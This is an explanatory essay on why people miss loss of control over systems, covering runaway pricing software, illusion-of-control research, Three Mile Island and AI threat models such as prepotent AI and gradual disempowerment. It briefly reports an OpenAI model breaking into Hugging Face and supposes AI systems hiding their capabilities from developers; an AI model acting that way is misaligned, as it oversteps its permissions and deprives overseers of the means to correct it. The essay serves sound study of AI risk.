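# Why people fail to recognise systems that are already out of control, and what this means for AI risk

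## What it means for a system to be out of control

A system is out of control when the people responsible for it can no longer reliably steer, correct or stop it. The system may be a machine, a company, a market or a piece of software. Sometimes the loss of control is obvious to everyone, as when a truck skids on ice. In other cases, the people in charge and most observers still believe the system is under control. Psychologists have tried to explain why this belief persists, as have sociologists who study accidents and, more recently, researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm.

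*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how two sellers' pricing software drove up the price of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic. Used copies started at $35.54, but when a member of Eisen's biology laboratory looked for the book on Amazon, the two new copies cost more than $1.7 million each. Once a day, the seller "profnath" set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, "bordeebook", and some hours later bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each daily round raised both prices by about 27 per cent, so they doubled about every three days. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), profnath then noticed and cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook followed at $134.97. If prices had started near that level and risen at the same rate throughout, the spiral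 had lasted about seven weeks. Nobody recorded what the sellers believed during that time, but they left their software running, as people do when they think a system is working.

### Control as setting and achieving goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where a goal is a desired state of the world, or range of states. Winning the lottery honestly does not count, because nobody can do it reliably, and neither does the sunrise, which will come whatever anyone does. An "entity" is whoever sets the goal (a person, a company, even a research community), and a "system" is whatever the entity uses to reach it. In ordinary speech, control means the power one thing has over another. Under this definition such power is useful but not enough, since a farmer who has a fine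 harvest but cannot cook still goes hungry.

*The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (Elkus, 2019) describes several traditions that use the word differently. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of feedback and communication in machines and animals), saw the difficulty as giving a machine a command that captured what one really wanted. The standard fable is Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who cannot stop the broom he has enchanted. Scholars of the "social shaping" of technology ask whose interests went into a design and who was left out. The political theorist Langdon Winner objected that the effects of a technology may have little to do with its origins. The goal-based definition can accommodate all of these worries if one specifies whose goals are at stake.

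A more radical objection is that control of this kind does not exist. Chin and colleagues discuss two social theorists, Watson and Brezovec, who hold that outsiders can disturb a political or economic system but never command it. They reply that the methods these critics recommend, such as watching how a system behaves and shaping its conditions, are close to what a person in control already does. Giving up the word "control" would also leave no way to tell steering that works from steering that fails. That seems right, but if so, we have to accept that control over a society will always look looser than control over a boiler.

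### Four requirements, and how each can fail unseen

Chin and colleagues draw on cybernetics and management theory to derive four things an entity needs to have control. It must be able to set and reset its goals. It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Its responses must be varied enough to handle whatever disturbs it, and its subsystems must work toward compatible ends. If any of these fails, the entity loses some control.

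An entity that cannot drop a goal when circumstances change may lose a more important one. For example, a tourist who refuses to leave a blocked road misses the flight and with it the holiday. Goal drift is harder to spot than a deadlocked parliament, which everybody can see is failing. Chin and colleagues give the example of a research community that slides from publishing good research to publishing as much as possible. Papers keep appearing throughout, and the field is doing better than ever by the number published, which has replaced the old goal.

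A thermostat controls temperature in a loop. It measures the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. Faults in sensing are especially likely to stay hidden because they remove the evidence that would expose them. Suppose a bus company plans its routes using data from passengers who use its timetable app. Elderly passengers seldom appear in the data, so cutting their routes looks harmless. Feedback can also arrive too late. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) quotes Wiener's example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Even with good sensors, a system can make bad decisions. In 2018, the software of an Uber test car detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6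 seconds before the car struck and killed her in Tempe, Arizona, but it failed to classify her accurately as a pedestrian or predict her path.

The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety states, roughly, that a system's range of responses has to match the range of disturbances it will meet. A heater that copes with a mild winter may be too weak for a blizzard, and a thermostat that takes one reading a year is useless however powerful the heater is. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system *can* do from what it *will* do, because only what it will do matters when a disturbance comes. They give the example of the Swiss air force, which in 2014 flew only during business hours and had to rely on France and Italy when an incident happened outside them. A system may show no sign that it lacks the necessary responses until it needs them, so a long record without trouble is weak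 evidence that it has them.

Finally, two goals are aligned, in this vocabulary, if actions taken towards one help to achieve the other. A delivery company might pay its drivers a bonus for completed deliveries and count a delivery whenever a driver scans a barcode at the right address. A dishonest driver could then scan a parcel and keep it, and the company would still record it as delivered. Subsystems on the same level can also work against each other. Chin and colleagues cite the two Amazon booksellers, whose rules each made some commercial sense alone but together raised the book's price beyond what any buyer would pay. Tighter alignment has a drawback, because rules that keep subsystems aligned usually reduce the variety of their responses.

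### Degrees, levels and points of view

Nobody has absolute control, since no loop is faultless and no system can handle every possible disturbance. Control is also specific to a goal. Chin and colleagues write this as a function, *f*(*g*, *s*), whose value is "yes" when *g* is a plausible goal and *s* is a system that can reliably achieve it. An entity controls goal *g* if it has some system *s* available for which *f*(*g*, *s*) is "yes". It may still lack control of another goal *h*, even if *h* is a step towards *g*.

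So a loss of control at one level need not spread to the next. A shepherd with a dog controls the flock without controlling each sheep. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four watertight compartments ruptured, and would probably have reached New York, but the iceberg opened five. Control also depends on whom we are considering. A driver who steals a truck and its load has excellent control of his own goals, but his employer has lost control of the delivery. To say whether a system is under control, we therefore have to specify who controls it and for what purpose.

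People often confuse being out of control with being harmful, unpredictable, complex or unowned. They confuse it most often with being harmful, but a broken thermostat on a warm day is uncontrolled and hurts nobody, while a factory can poison a river under the complete control of its owners. An uncontrolled system can also be predictable and simple. Eisen could forecast the next price of the fly book to five significant digits while the price was running away, and the mechanism consisted of two multiplications. Complexity makes control harder to achieve but does not rule it out, since the Apollo programme employed up to 400,000 people at its height and put a man on the moon as intended. Critch and Krueger observe that the internet has no owner and is hard to shut down by legitimate means, but they also point out that the Internet Engineering Task Force, a community without a formal hierarchy,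 governs the internet's protocols. Ownership does not guarantee control either, since the booksellers owned outright the pricing rules that made the price run away.

### Four tests

The requirements suggest four questions that an observer could put to any system, always with a particular group and a particular goal in mind.

1. Can anyone state the goal? If the people responsible cannot say what the system is for, or give incompatible answers, nobody can tell whether it is on course.
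2. Can anyone see the deviation? Someone has to be looking, at a measure that would actually change if things went wrong.
3. Can they act in time? Wiener's worry was a machine whose action is so fast and irrevocable that people lack the data to intervene before it is complete.
4. Can they show that acting works? A past correction or a realistic drill counts as evidence. An off switch that nobody has tried shows only that someone meant to have one.

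Critch and Krueger use "control" in a narrower sense that fits the questions about action. They mean the ability to keep or regain hold of a situation when people can no longer understand or instruct an AI system by the normal means. Their plainest example is unplugging the system.

The booksellers do fairly well on this list. Eisen could work out that profnath aimed to be slightly cheaper than its rival, and guess that bordeebook aimed to charge enough to buy the book elsewhere if an order came in. When profnath finally acted, the price fell within a day. The price had still been out of control, because nobody was watching it and people cannot correct what they do not see. This loss of control was mild and easily reversed. In a harder case, the people responsible can see the deviation clearly but have no action that works.

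### Two ways of being wrong

An observer can wrongly believe that a system is controlled or that it is out of control. A recognition failure is the first of these errors, made when the available evidence shows that the system is not controlled. The planners at the bus company make this error if they have letters from stranded passengers on their desks. If no such evidence is within their reach, they are mistaken but have not failed to recognise anything. Evidence was available to the booksellers, since their prices were on a public page.

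A false alarm is the belief that a system is out of control when it is not. One cause is looking for control at the wrong level. An observer who notices that no manager chooses a driver's turns might conclude that the delivery company has lost control of its deliveries, although they arrive on time. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci has argued that institutions sometimes have to give up control of details to keep control of larger aims, so loose control of details may even be a sign that an institution is working well.

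False alarms also have psychological causes. *Three Biases That Made Me Believe in AI Risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to anchoring, in which a familiar figure or scale skews an estimate. The essay argues that because writers on catastrophe express the stakes as powers of ten but probabilities as percentages, and a percentage with thirty zeros after the decimal point looks absurd, people settle on a probability that is far too high. This would explain an overestimate if the true probability is minute, but it cannot show that it is minute, which is what the two sides dispute.

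### Unrecognised prepotence

Turing and Wiener warned decades ago that people might lose control of machines. In AI safety, Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, defined the more specific problem that the builders might not realise they had lost control. Critch and Krueger call an AI system "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and if no group of people could then stop or reverse the change, even if all of them agreed to try. Such a system need not be generally more intelligent than people, just as a virus can kill a large animal by getting past a single defence, the immune system.

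Unrecognised prepotence occurs when developers deploy a system without knowing that it is or will become prepotent. They may release a system that is already prepotent because they never assessed it or got the assessment wrong. When a system becomes prepotent after release, Critch and Krueger distinguish developers who lack information about its effects, those who have the information but neglect it, and those who study it closely but cannot work out what it implies. Only some of these cases would strictly count as recognition failures. Critch and Krueger add that a system might behave in ways that hide its capabilities, whether or not one calls that deception. Because nobody can stop a prepotent system once it is running, any demonstration that stopping it works would have to come before deployment.

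In 2018 Critch drafted an explanation of why capable developers might miss prepotence, but it did not appear in the 2020 report. A prospective co-author asked him to remove it, fearing that academic AI researchers would know too little cognitive science, and then withdrew from the project anyway. Critch released the passage some years later as *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk* ("x-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction). It names two biases that could hide prepotence: the illusion of control, which is expecting to have more influence over an outcome than one does, and scope insensitivity, which is treating a stake a thousand times larger much like the smaller one. Three more biases could lead developers to overestimate how compatible a system's behaviour is with human survival. Developers may persist with a failing design because they have already invested in it,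 grow fond of a system just by being exposed to it, or assume that bad outcomes happen to other people.

Critch chose psychological effects that had held up when many other findings in the field had not. For the mere exposure effect, he cites a meta-analysis of 208 experiments. This is good evidence that the biases exist in general, but much weaker evidence about AI developers. The closest evidence in the excerpt is a finding that software teams tend to escalate their commitment to failing approaches, so the list is best read as a set of hypotheses.

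A reader replying to *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk* on the forum LessWrong argued that Critch had left out the most important bias, motivated reasoning, in which people give more weight to evidence when they like its conclusion. Another reader disputed his claim that a system whose prepotence goes unrecognised is also likely to be misaligned, meaning at odds with human survival. This reader argued that misjudging what a system can do is in principle independent of what it is disposed to do. That is true in principle, but Critch and Krueger argue that developers who think they are building a weaker system will have designed their safety precautions for that weaker system.

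Critch also wrote that scope insensitivity could make people overestimate these risks as easily as underestimate them, and that exaggerated fear would deprive humanity of the technology's benefits. He left overestimation out of his agenda because he saw no sign that fear was holding back AI development, as researchers were well funded and generally optimistic about their own work.

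## Which existing systems are said to be out of control

Critch was writing about AI systems that nobody had built yet, but other writers believe that systems people already live with, including markets, governments and technology as a whole, are out of control without most people noticing. If they are right, unrecognised loss of control is common and AI is only the latest case.

The claim that existing systems are out of control is plainly true in a mild form. Chin and colleagues conclude that loss of control was possible long before anyone built a powerful AI, and their examples include ordinary mishaps, such as people missing trains, companies damaging goods and governments losing elections. Most such losses stay small because something absorbs them, as when a passenger who misses one train catches the next. Chin and colleagues therefore care more about whether a system's failures fade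 or grow than about whether it ever fails. The dispute is over whether any very large system is already failing in a way that nothing will absorb.

### Technology as a whole

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), Langdon Winner examines runaway technology as a theme in political thought. In a passage quoted in the essay *Reframing Technocracy*, he replaces the familiar question "Who governs?" with "What governs?". He asks whether certain conditions and necessities determine how an advanced technological society operates, whoever holds office.

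Technological drift, as Winner calls it, is one process that could produce this result. According to an essay on The Society Pages, societies commit themselves to networks of technology gradually, without realising how hard it will be to back out. Each device needs other devices, and those need others. A town that adopts the car, for example, soon needs fuel stations, wide roads and parking. Nobody votes for its shops and houses to spread out, but after a few decades they may be so far apart that hardly anyone can manage without driving.

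Winner also describes "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to match the technical means available, according to Mars Hill Audio's introduction to an excerpt from the book. This is the same kind of goal drift as in the research community that came to count its papers, but it happens across a whole society and would be just as hard to detect.

The argument from drift is weakened by the fact that people may still be able to give up a technology when doing so is hard. Refrigerators and spray cans once depended on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that damage the ozone layer. Chin and colleagues use the response to CFCs as their example of a working control loop for all of humanity. Scientists detected that the ozone layer was thinning, governments agreed to ban the gases, the bans took effect, and the layer has been slowly recovering.

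The same example counts against the broader argument that people never controlled technology and so cannot lose control of it. Chin and colleagues attribute this view to the computer scientist Edward Lee. Lee's *Are We Losing Control?* (2021) argues that technology develops by a kind of Darwinian evolution in which humans are "the agents of mutation". Engineers keep producing variations but do not design the outcome. *Are We In Control?* (2024) adds that even if every deliberate design decision were ethical, this would offer little assurance against bad results. Lee's own wording is milder than the view attributed to him. He says that people have much less control than they think, which allows that they have some.

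Even if the sweeping version were true, it would mainly be an objection to the word "loss". A system can be uncontrolled from its first day, and someone who wrongly believes they control it is as mistaken as someone who has just lost control and hasn't noticed.

Most scholars of technology would disagree with Winner and Lee for a different reason. According to Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?*, academic specialists generally hold that society shapes technology, while almost every influential American who speaks about AI, including the computer scientists, describes it as in some way out of control. The specialists are surely right that people make these systems, but this does not show that anyone controls them, since people also wrote the two booksellers' pricing rules.

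### Societies that need their people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) take a more positive view of the present. They call today's economies, cultures and states "fairly aligned", meaning that they broadly produce what people want, but they worry about what keeps them aligned. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also unintentionally, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues consider the unintended steering more important, and easier to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

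A customer can reliably buy a cup of coffee, for example, because farmers, hauliers and baristas find it worth their while to supply it, and she has money to pay them because somebody finds her work useful too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Even the cruellest regimes in history needed people to farm, fight and administer. That need left those people some influence and eventually brought down systems that could not meet basic needs.

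If AI came to do most of this work, both kinds of steering would weaken. A strike has no force when machines can do the job. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. The losses could also reinforce one another, because companies that gain economic power can use it to influence law and public opinion, and so gain more. Kulveit and colleagues call the result gradual disempowerment, a step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state.

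They distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. Everyone would notice absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps through investments or a basic income, but direct a shrinking part of the economy. GDP would grow and households might feel richer, so governments would see no warning in the figures they normally watch.

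Kulveit and colleagues forecast a loss of control, and they assume that existing societies have not already escaped it. Some evidence challenges that assumption. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy issues in the United States between 1981 and 2002, and found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. The share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19 per cent in 2017 to 28 per cent in 2023. Thomas Kane, an education researcher at Harvard, dates a long decline in school learning to the years when policymakers loosened test-based accountability, which he calls switching off an early warning system.

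If this is a fair picture, AI would be arriving in societies whose institutions already serve ends other than the public's and whose citizens are less able to notice. These societies would hand decisions to machines sooner and find it harder to take them back. That is a reasonable amendment to the forecast, but the evidence that control has already been lost is mixed. The policy finding is about whose goals the American government serves. If wealthy citizens and lobbies can reliably get what they want from the government, then they control it, even if the majority does not. The school results are better evidence, because removing a measurement is a fault in a control loop. But falling scores alone cannot show that the people who run schools are unable to reverse the decline.

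The evidence does not quite refute Kulveit and colleagues either. They explain in a footnote that they mean only that some mechanisms now keep societal systems partly in line with what people want, not that these systems are just or satisfy people completely. That claim is much easier to defend than "fairly aligned", but it leaves open how much alignment there is to lose.

### The race to build AI

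A more specific candidate is the development of AI itself. *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* (Gardels, 2026) reports the views of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, shortly after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Russell describes a "loss-of-control transition", after which people no longer have a say in what happens, and an earlier transition that is much harder to perceive.

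The earlier transition comes when the time left before control is lost becomes shorter than the time needed to work out how to control such systems. Nothing goes wrong at that point, and operators may still control every existing system. But if a solution needs fifteen years of research and dangerous systems are ten years away, the research will not finish in time.

"Most of the people I talk to say we have already passed that point," Russell says. This is weak evidence, because nobody can measure *L* or *S*, and the people Russell talks to are unlikely to be a representative sample. The earlier transition can also be reversed, since slowing development would lengthen *L* and more safety research might shorten *S*, but the later one may be irreversible. The break-in at Hugging Face was serious, but it was far from leaving humanity with no say.

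Russell's account of the companies is a more persuasive example of something already out of control. He says employees tell him they do not know how to solve the control problem and are not really working on it, because they have to release the next version before their competitors do. He thinks a chief executive who stopped alone would lose the business and then the job. He adds that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both said in 2026 that they wanted to stop, but only if everyone else did. No company can set the pace of the industry, even though each decides when to release its own system. The answer to Winner's question "What governs?" is fairly clearly competition here. Governments might be able to impose an agreement, and Russell takes the two men's remarks as a signal that they should.

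### Control that nobody holds alone

An obvious objection is that no single person has ever controlled an industry or an economy, yet most of them work tolerably well. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet policy, argues this in an Internet Governance Project essay attacking what he saw as a panic about AI. He distinguishes three orders of control. First-order control keeps an individual alive or a machine on its task, as when a hungry person eats. Second-order control arises from many people pursuing their own purposes at once, and includes languages, laws, bureaucracies and prices. Third-order control is public policy, through which people act together to change the results of the other two.

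On this view, the price system is a form of human control even though no human directs it, and people who find it alarming have misunderstood how societies work. Mueller thinks AI is also under human control, because machines have no values, must be told what to pursue, and have an off switch. He accepts that an autonomous weapon may kill people unintentionally, but says a train or a car may do so too, and he holds the humans who built and deployed the weapon responsible.

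Mueller is right that control can exist without a controller in the ordinary sense. His argument is weaker where it moves from responsibility to control. The owner of a runaway train is responsible for it because it ran away, but being responsible doesn't stop the train. His third order of control also requires that enough people find an outcome undesirable and that political institutions permit them to act. The other side mostly disputes whether those conditions hold. Kulveit and colleagues could accept his whole account of how prices and laws coordinate people today and still ask what would happen to that coordination once people did little of the work.

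In *An Outside View of AI Control* (2017), the economist Robin Hanson compares AI with everything people have had to control before. He imagines a mostly peaceful future in which software does nearly all jobs and no single system becomes far more capable than the rest. Physical devices have narrow tasks, so the usual dangers are that they work badly or that hostile people get control of them. Organisations have broader tasks, and Hanson concedes that they "can drift out of control". They may look responsive and useful while working mainly to preserve themselves. This describes unrecognised loss of control as well as anything Winner offers.

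Hanson argues that people can live with this. Large organisations waste more than small ones, and some of the people in them do little, but their users still get what they want at a somewhat higher price. The people who set up an organisation or take part in it bear most of the losses, so they have good reason to fix it. They also tend to work out how to fix it after seeing a real organisation go wrong. Someone trying a thousand years ago to work out how to control a modern firm or government agency would have achieved little, and it was not too late to start once firms and agencies existed.

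This is the best argument against the claim that large systems are already out of control, because it explains why their faults have not been ruinous. It assumes that losses stay local and that there is time to learn from them. Hanson notes that "local" effects reach further as the world becomes more connected, and that early design choices become hard to change. The attack on Hugging Face also harmed a company that had not deployed the model. Hanson estimated that AI of this kind was several centuries away, which would have left plenty of time to learn, but few people working on AI would now rely on that estimate.

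The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest modern defence of existing methods of control in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They reject the idea that technology determines its own future, and they distinguish an AI system's capability from its power to change its surroundings. They accept that capability may keep rising, but argue that it leads to a loss of control only if people let it turn into power, which society can prevent with methods it already has. Auditors can check a system before and during use, and designers can limit its access, make its actions reversible, or build in a circuit breaker that halts it when it crosses a set limit.

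Financial markets offer some support. In the "flash crash" of 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered in just over half an hour, and high-speed automated trading probably played a part. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that new curbs on trading followed, including circuit breakers. Regulators also acted after the 2008 financial crisis. According to Chin and colleagues, regulators now sort the most important banks into five bands, with stricter capital requirements in each higher band, and keep the top band empty to deter any bank from growing into it. Hanson expects repairs of this kind, made after damage has shown where they are needed.

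Narayanan and Kapoor see racing between companies as an old problem too. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking firms once sacrificed safety to compete, until regulation made them bear the costs. Among makers of self-driving cars, Waymo, the careful company, has done better than Cruise, which lost its licence, and Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit. They do not claim that this always happens. They leave out military AI and name social media as an exception.

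Social media may be the strongest candidate for an out-of-control system among those that already use AI. Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 field experiment with about 5,000 users of X, in which switching on the algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative. The change persisted after they switched back to a chronological feed. The feed may have shifted users' politics without anyone choosing that effect. But the experiment measured only the feed's influence on users, so it could not show whether the company's owners were unable to correct the effect or were content to leave it.

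### Greenhouse-gas emissions as a test case

The disagreement is easier to judge in a single case, such as that of the governments that signed the 2015 Paris Agreement with the shared goal of holding global warming well below 2°C.

They can state the goal, and they had set earlier ones, such as the emissions cuts in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. They can also see the deviation. Instruments on Mauna Loa in Hawaii have measured carbon dioxide in the air since 1958, and the yearly average has kept rising.

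People disagree about whether governments can act in time. Governments can use taxes, bans and cleaner sources of energy. But each country pays for its own cuts while sharing the benefit with everyone, and carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that late cuts do not quickly undo earlier emissions. The ban on CFCs shows that a treaty can change what the whole world puts into the atmosphere, but it was an easier case because CFCs had a limited range of uses, while fossil fuels are used throughout the economy. Global carbon dioxide emissions are higher today than when governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol.

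A follower of Winner would say that societies drifted into dependence on fossil fuels and then came to want the life those fuels make possible. Mueller's three orders suggest instead that emissions come from billions of human decisions that policy can alter, so if emissions continue, people have not yet wanted badly enough to stop them. Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy of making polluters pay has worked within countries, but a government had authority over each of the industries they mention, and no government has authority over all the others. The case is also awkward for Hanson. People have used fossil fuels to get much of what they wanted, as he would expect, but much of the harm falls on people who burned very little and have no power to repair it.

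The two sides can agree on nearly all the facts and still disagree about whether emissions are out of control, because they disagree about whether an unused power counts as control. If control means reliably achieving one's goals, it does not. By that definition, governments as a group do not control emissions, because they are not on course for the goal they set, even if a particular government controls its own emissions.

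Emissions can be out of control without people failing to recognise it. The United Nations Environment Programme reports every year on the gap between the emissions cuts governments have promised and the cuts their goal requires, and most officials who work on the problem know roughly how large that gap is. A minister who believes that signing a climate agreement has put emissions on course to meet the goal would be a better example of failing to recognise the problem.

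## Mistaking influence for control

A minister who signs a climate agreement to cut emissions and then sees them fall may well conclude that she caused the fall. *Illusions of Control*, a review article in the journal *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, offers one explanation, called the control heuristic. People judge how much control they have by whether they intended the outcome and whether they can see a connection between it and their actions.

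When an outcome follows something people did, they tend to assume they caused it. They are usually right, as when someone presses a switch and a lamp lights up. They are wrong when the outcome would have happened anyway. For example, a government might credit its climate policy for a fall in emissions that happened because a recession closed factories. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes a button on some slot machines that lets the player stop the reels. The result is already fixed once the reels are spinning, so the button changes only when the player sees it. Yet many gamblers who win after pressing it feel strongly that they caused the win.

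### What happens without the action

Psychologists who study these judgements often use a measure of contingency, written Δ*P*. It is the probability of the outcome when a person acts, minus its probability when the person does not act:

Δ*P* = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

As an everyday example of a useless action, Clark and Wohl say that most people, when they are late, press a lift's "door close" button that the building's managers have disabled. Suppose a passenger takes the lift 100 times, presses the button on 80 of them, and notes whether the doors shut within five seconds.

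| | Doors shut in time | Doors stayed open longer | Share shut in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed the button | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| Did not press | 15 | 5 | 75% |

Here Δ*P* is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, so the button does nothing. But the passenger has seen the doors close 60 times after pressing it, and only 15 times without pressing it. If the doors had closed in time on 3 of the 20 trips without a press, Δ*P* would be 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60, and the button would have a large effect. The top row of the table would be the same in both cases, so she cannot tell whether the button works by considering only the trips on which she pressed it.

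Clark and Wohl report that people are more likely to see a false connection between their actions and a good outcome when they act often and when the outcome is common. Someone who acts every time never sees what happens when they don't. This is normal for people who run important systems. An engineer who carries out the same safety procedure before every launch cannot learn from the launches alone whether it prevents anything, and has to test it some other way.

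The measure can also mislead if the two rows differ in other respects. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, those patients may recover less often than the others even though the drug helps them.

An action has influence if it changes the chance of an outcome, but it gives control only if it reliably produces that outcome. Even with the working button, the doors stay open too long one time in four.

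### Langer's lottery tickets

*The Illusion of Control* (Langer, 1975) named the illusion and defined it as expecting a higher probability of personal success than the objective odds warrant. Langer predicted that people would make this mistake in games of pure chance that had features of games of skill, namely choice, involvement, competition and familiarity.

In her best-known experiment, office workers could buy a $1 lottery ticket, which was a card with a picture of a football player. Twenty-seven people chose their own card, while the experimenter gave 26 others a card matching one that somebody had chosen. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. People who had chosen their card wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96.

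In another of the experiments, participants learned the three numbers on their ticket either over several days or all at once. They could then exchange that ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Sixty-four per cent of those who learned their numbers gradually kept the original ticket, compared with 32 per cent of those who learned them all at once.

But a selling price is a poor measure of what someone believes about the odds. Even people who had not chosen their tickets wanted almost twice what they had paid, which suggests that people value a thing more once they own it. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that the choosers may have liked the player on their card or feared selling a winning ticket.

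In 1996, Paul Presson and Victor Benassi published a meta-analysis of 53 experiments and found an overall effect in the direction Langer had predicted. The effect was larger when people rated how well they could predict outcomes than when they rated how well they could control them. Presson and Benassi also noted that few of the experiments had measured whether people thought they directly affected the outcome, so it was not clear that all of the effect was an illusion of control.

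Klusowski and colleagues tested the effect of choice in 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants. In seven lottery experiments, people who chose their own numbers or colours felt no more likely to win than people who received them at random. Another experiment checked that the method could detect a difference when there was one. When all six numbers had the same 35 per cent chance of winning, choosers and non-choosers both bet an average of 18 cents out of 50. When the chances ranged from 10 to 60 per cent, so that choosing well helped, the choosers bet 25 cents and the others 20.

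The researchers found an effect only when they asked people to estimate the probability that a particular box held a prize. With three boxes, people who chose their box gave it a 35.6 per cent chance on average, and people who were assigned one gave it 32.1 per cent. About three-quarters of participants gave the correct answer of one in three. The rest tended to think that some boxes were luckier than others. Klusowski and colleagues also asked some people for their estimates before they had a box, and concluded that people already held these beliefs before choosing and picked the box they thought was lucky when they could.

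Clark and Wohl find this convincing but think it leaves much of Langer's idea intact. Someone who plays family birthdays in a lottery already believes those numbers are special, and choosing the numbers lets them act on that belief. Other tests have had mixed results. Clark and Wohl report that Robert Ladouceur's team in Quebec struggled to reproduce Langer's effects with coins and dice, although gamblers who thought aloud while playing expressed many mistaken beliefs about skill and chance. In *Click’n’Roll* (2016), the economists Filippin and Crosetto let some participants in a risk-taking game control how the uncertainty was resolved, and found no sign of the illusion.

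The effect of early success has held up better. Langer and Roth had people guess coin tosses that were rigged so that some got most of their correct guesses near the start. In *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*, Eben, Chen and colleagues (2022) repeated the study with 289 people. Early winners again felt better able to predict the tosses, though the effects were smaller than in the original. This suggests that the manager of a risky project should worry less about having chosen its design than about a string of good results in its first months.

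### When people have more control than they think

Most of these experiments gave people no control, so they could err only by overestimating it. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, asked what happens when people do have control. Collins (2016), in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, describes an experiment in which clicking a mouse changed the colour of a screen with varying reliability. Participants overestimated their control when clicking worked 0 or 15 per cent of the time, underestimated it when clicking worked 85 per cent of the time, and were accurate only when it always worked.

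Gino and colleagues conclude that people estimate their control imperfectly and that earlier researchers had seen only half of the pattern. This could happen even if people had no wish to be in charge. Suppose someone is unsure what she has observed, so her estimate gives 70 per cent of the weight to the true figure and 30 per cent to a guess of 50. If her true control is 15 per cent, she will estimate 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 50 = 25.5 per cent. If it is 85 per cent, she will estimate 74.5 per cent. Under this rule she would also underestimate perfect control, but the participants did not, perhaps because an action that works every time leaves little to be unsure about.

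There is reason to be careful with this paper because Gino has been accused of falsifying data in other papers, an accusation she denies. After the allegations, her collaborators examined their joint work in a project called Many Co-Authors. One of them, Don Moore, told the project that Gino had handled all the data files for these studies. He also reported that a direct replication of the second study largely produced the original results. This gives the finding some support independent of the original data, but the replication covers only one of the three studies.

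If this is right, the illusion of control, which Critch listed among the biases that could mislead AI developers, should be strongest where developers have little control. Where they have a lot, the same poor calibration would lead them to underestimate it and raise false alarms. A regulator might think its effective powers are nearly useless because they sometimes fail, and then either leave them unused or demand much harsher ones.

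### The valve at Three Mile Island

People who run a large machine often cannot see the outcome and have to rely on an instrument. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system. It should have closed again within seconds but stuck open. A lamp in the control room went out, and the operators believed that the valve had shut. But the lamp showed only whether the valve's control mechanism had power. It went out when the equipment sent the command to close, whether or not the valve had closed.

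Cooling water escaped for more than two hours, and part of the reactor core melted. The lamp had been reliable as long as the valve responded to commands, so years of normal operation would have given the operators no reason to distrust it. It became misleading when the valve failed to respond and the operators needed to know about the failure.

The pipe beyond the valve was also unusually hot, but the operators put this down to a leak they already knew about. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade of confusing and partly contradictory readings, in a combination the operators had not been trained to handle. It seems harsh to say they ignored plain evidence, though the evidence was good enough for a supervisor who arrived later that morning to suspect the valve and have a backup valve closed, which stopped the leak.

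### Why controllable hazards seem safer

People judge nuclear power stations differently from cars, partly because of how much control they feel they have. From the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to pesticides, on qualities such as how new the hazard was, how much people dreaded it, and whether those exposed could control it. The researchers then used a statistical method called factor analysis to group qualities whose ratings rose and fell together.

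Two dimensions accounted for most of the variation. A hazard scored high on "dread" if people saw it as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in who bore the risk. It scored high on "unknown risk" if it was new, hard to observe, delayed in its effects or poorly understood by scientists. The higher a hazard scored on dread, which included perceived lack of control, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

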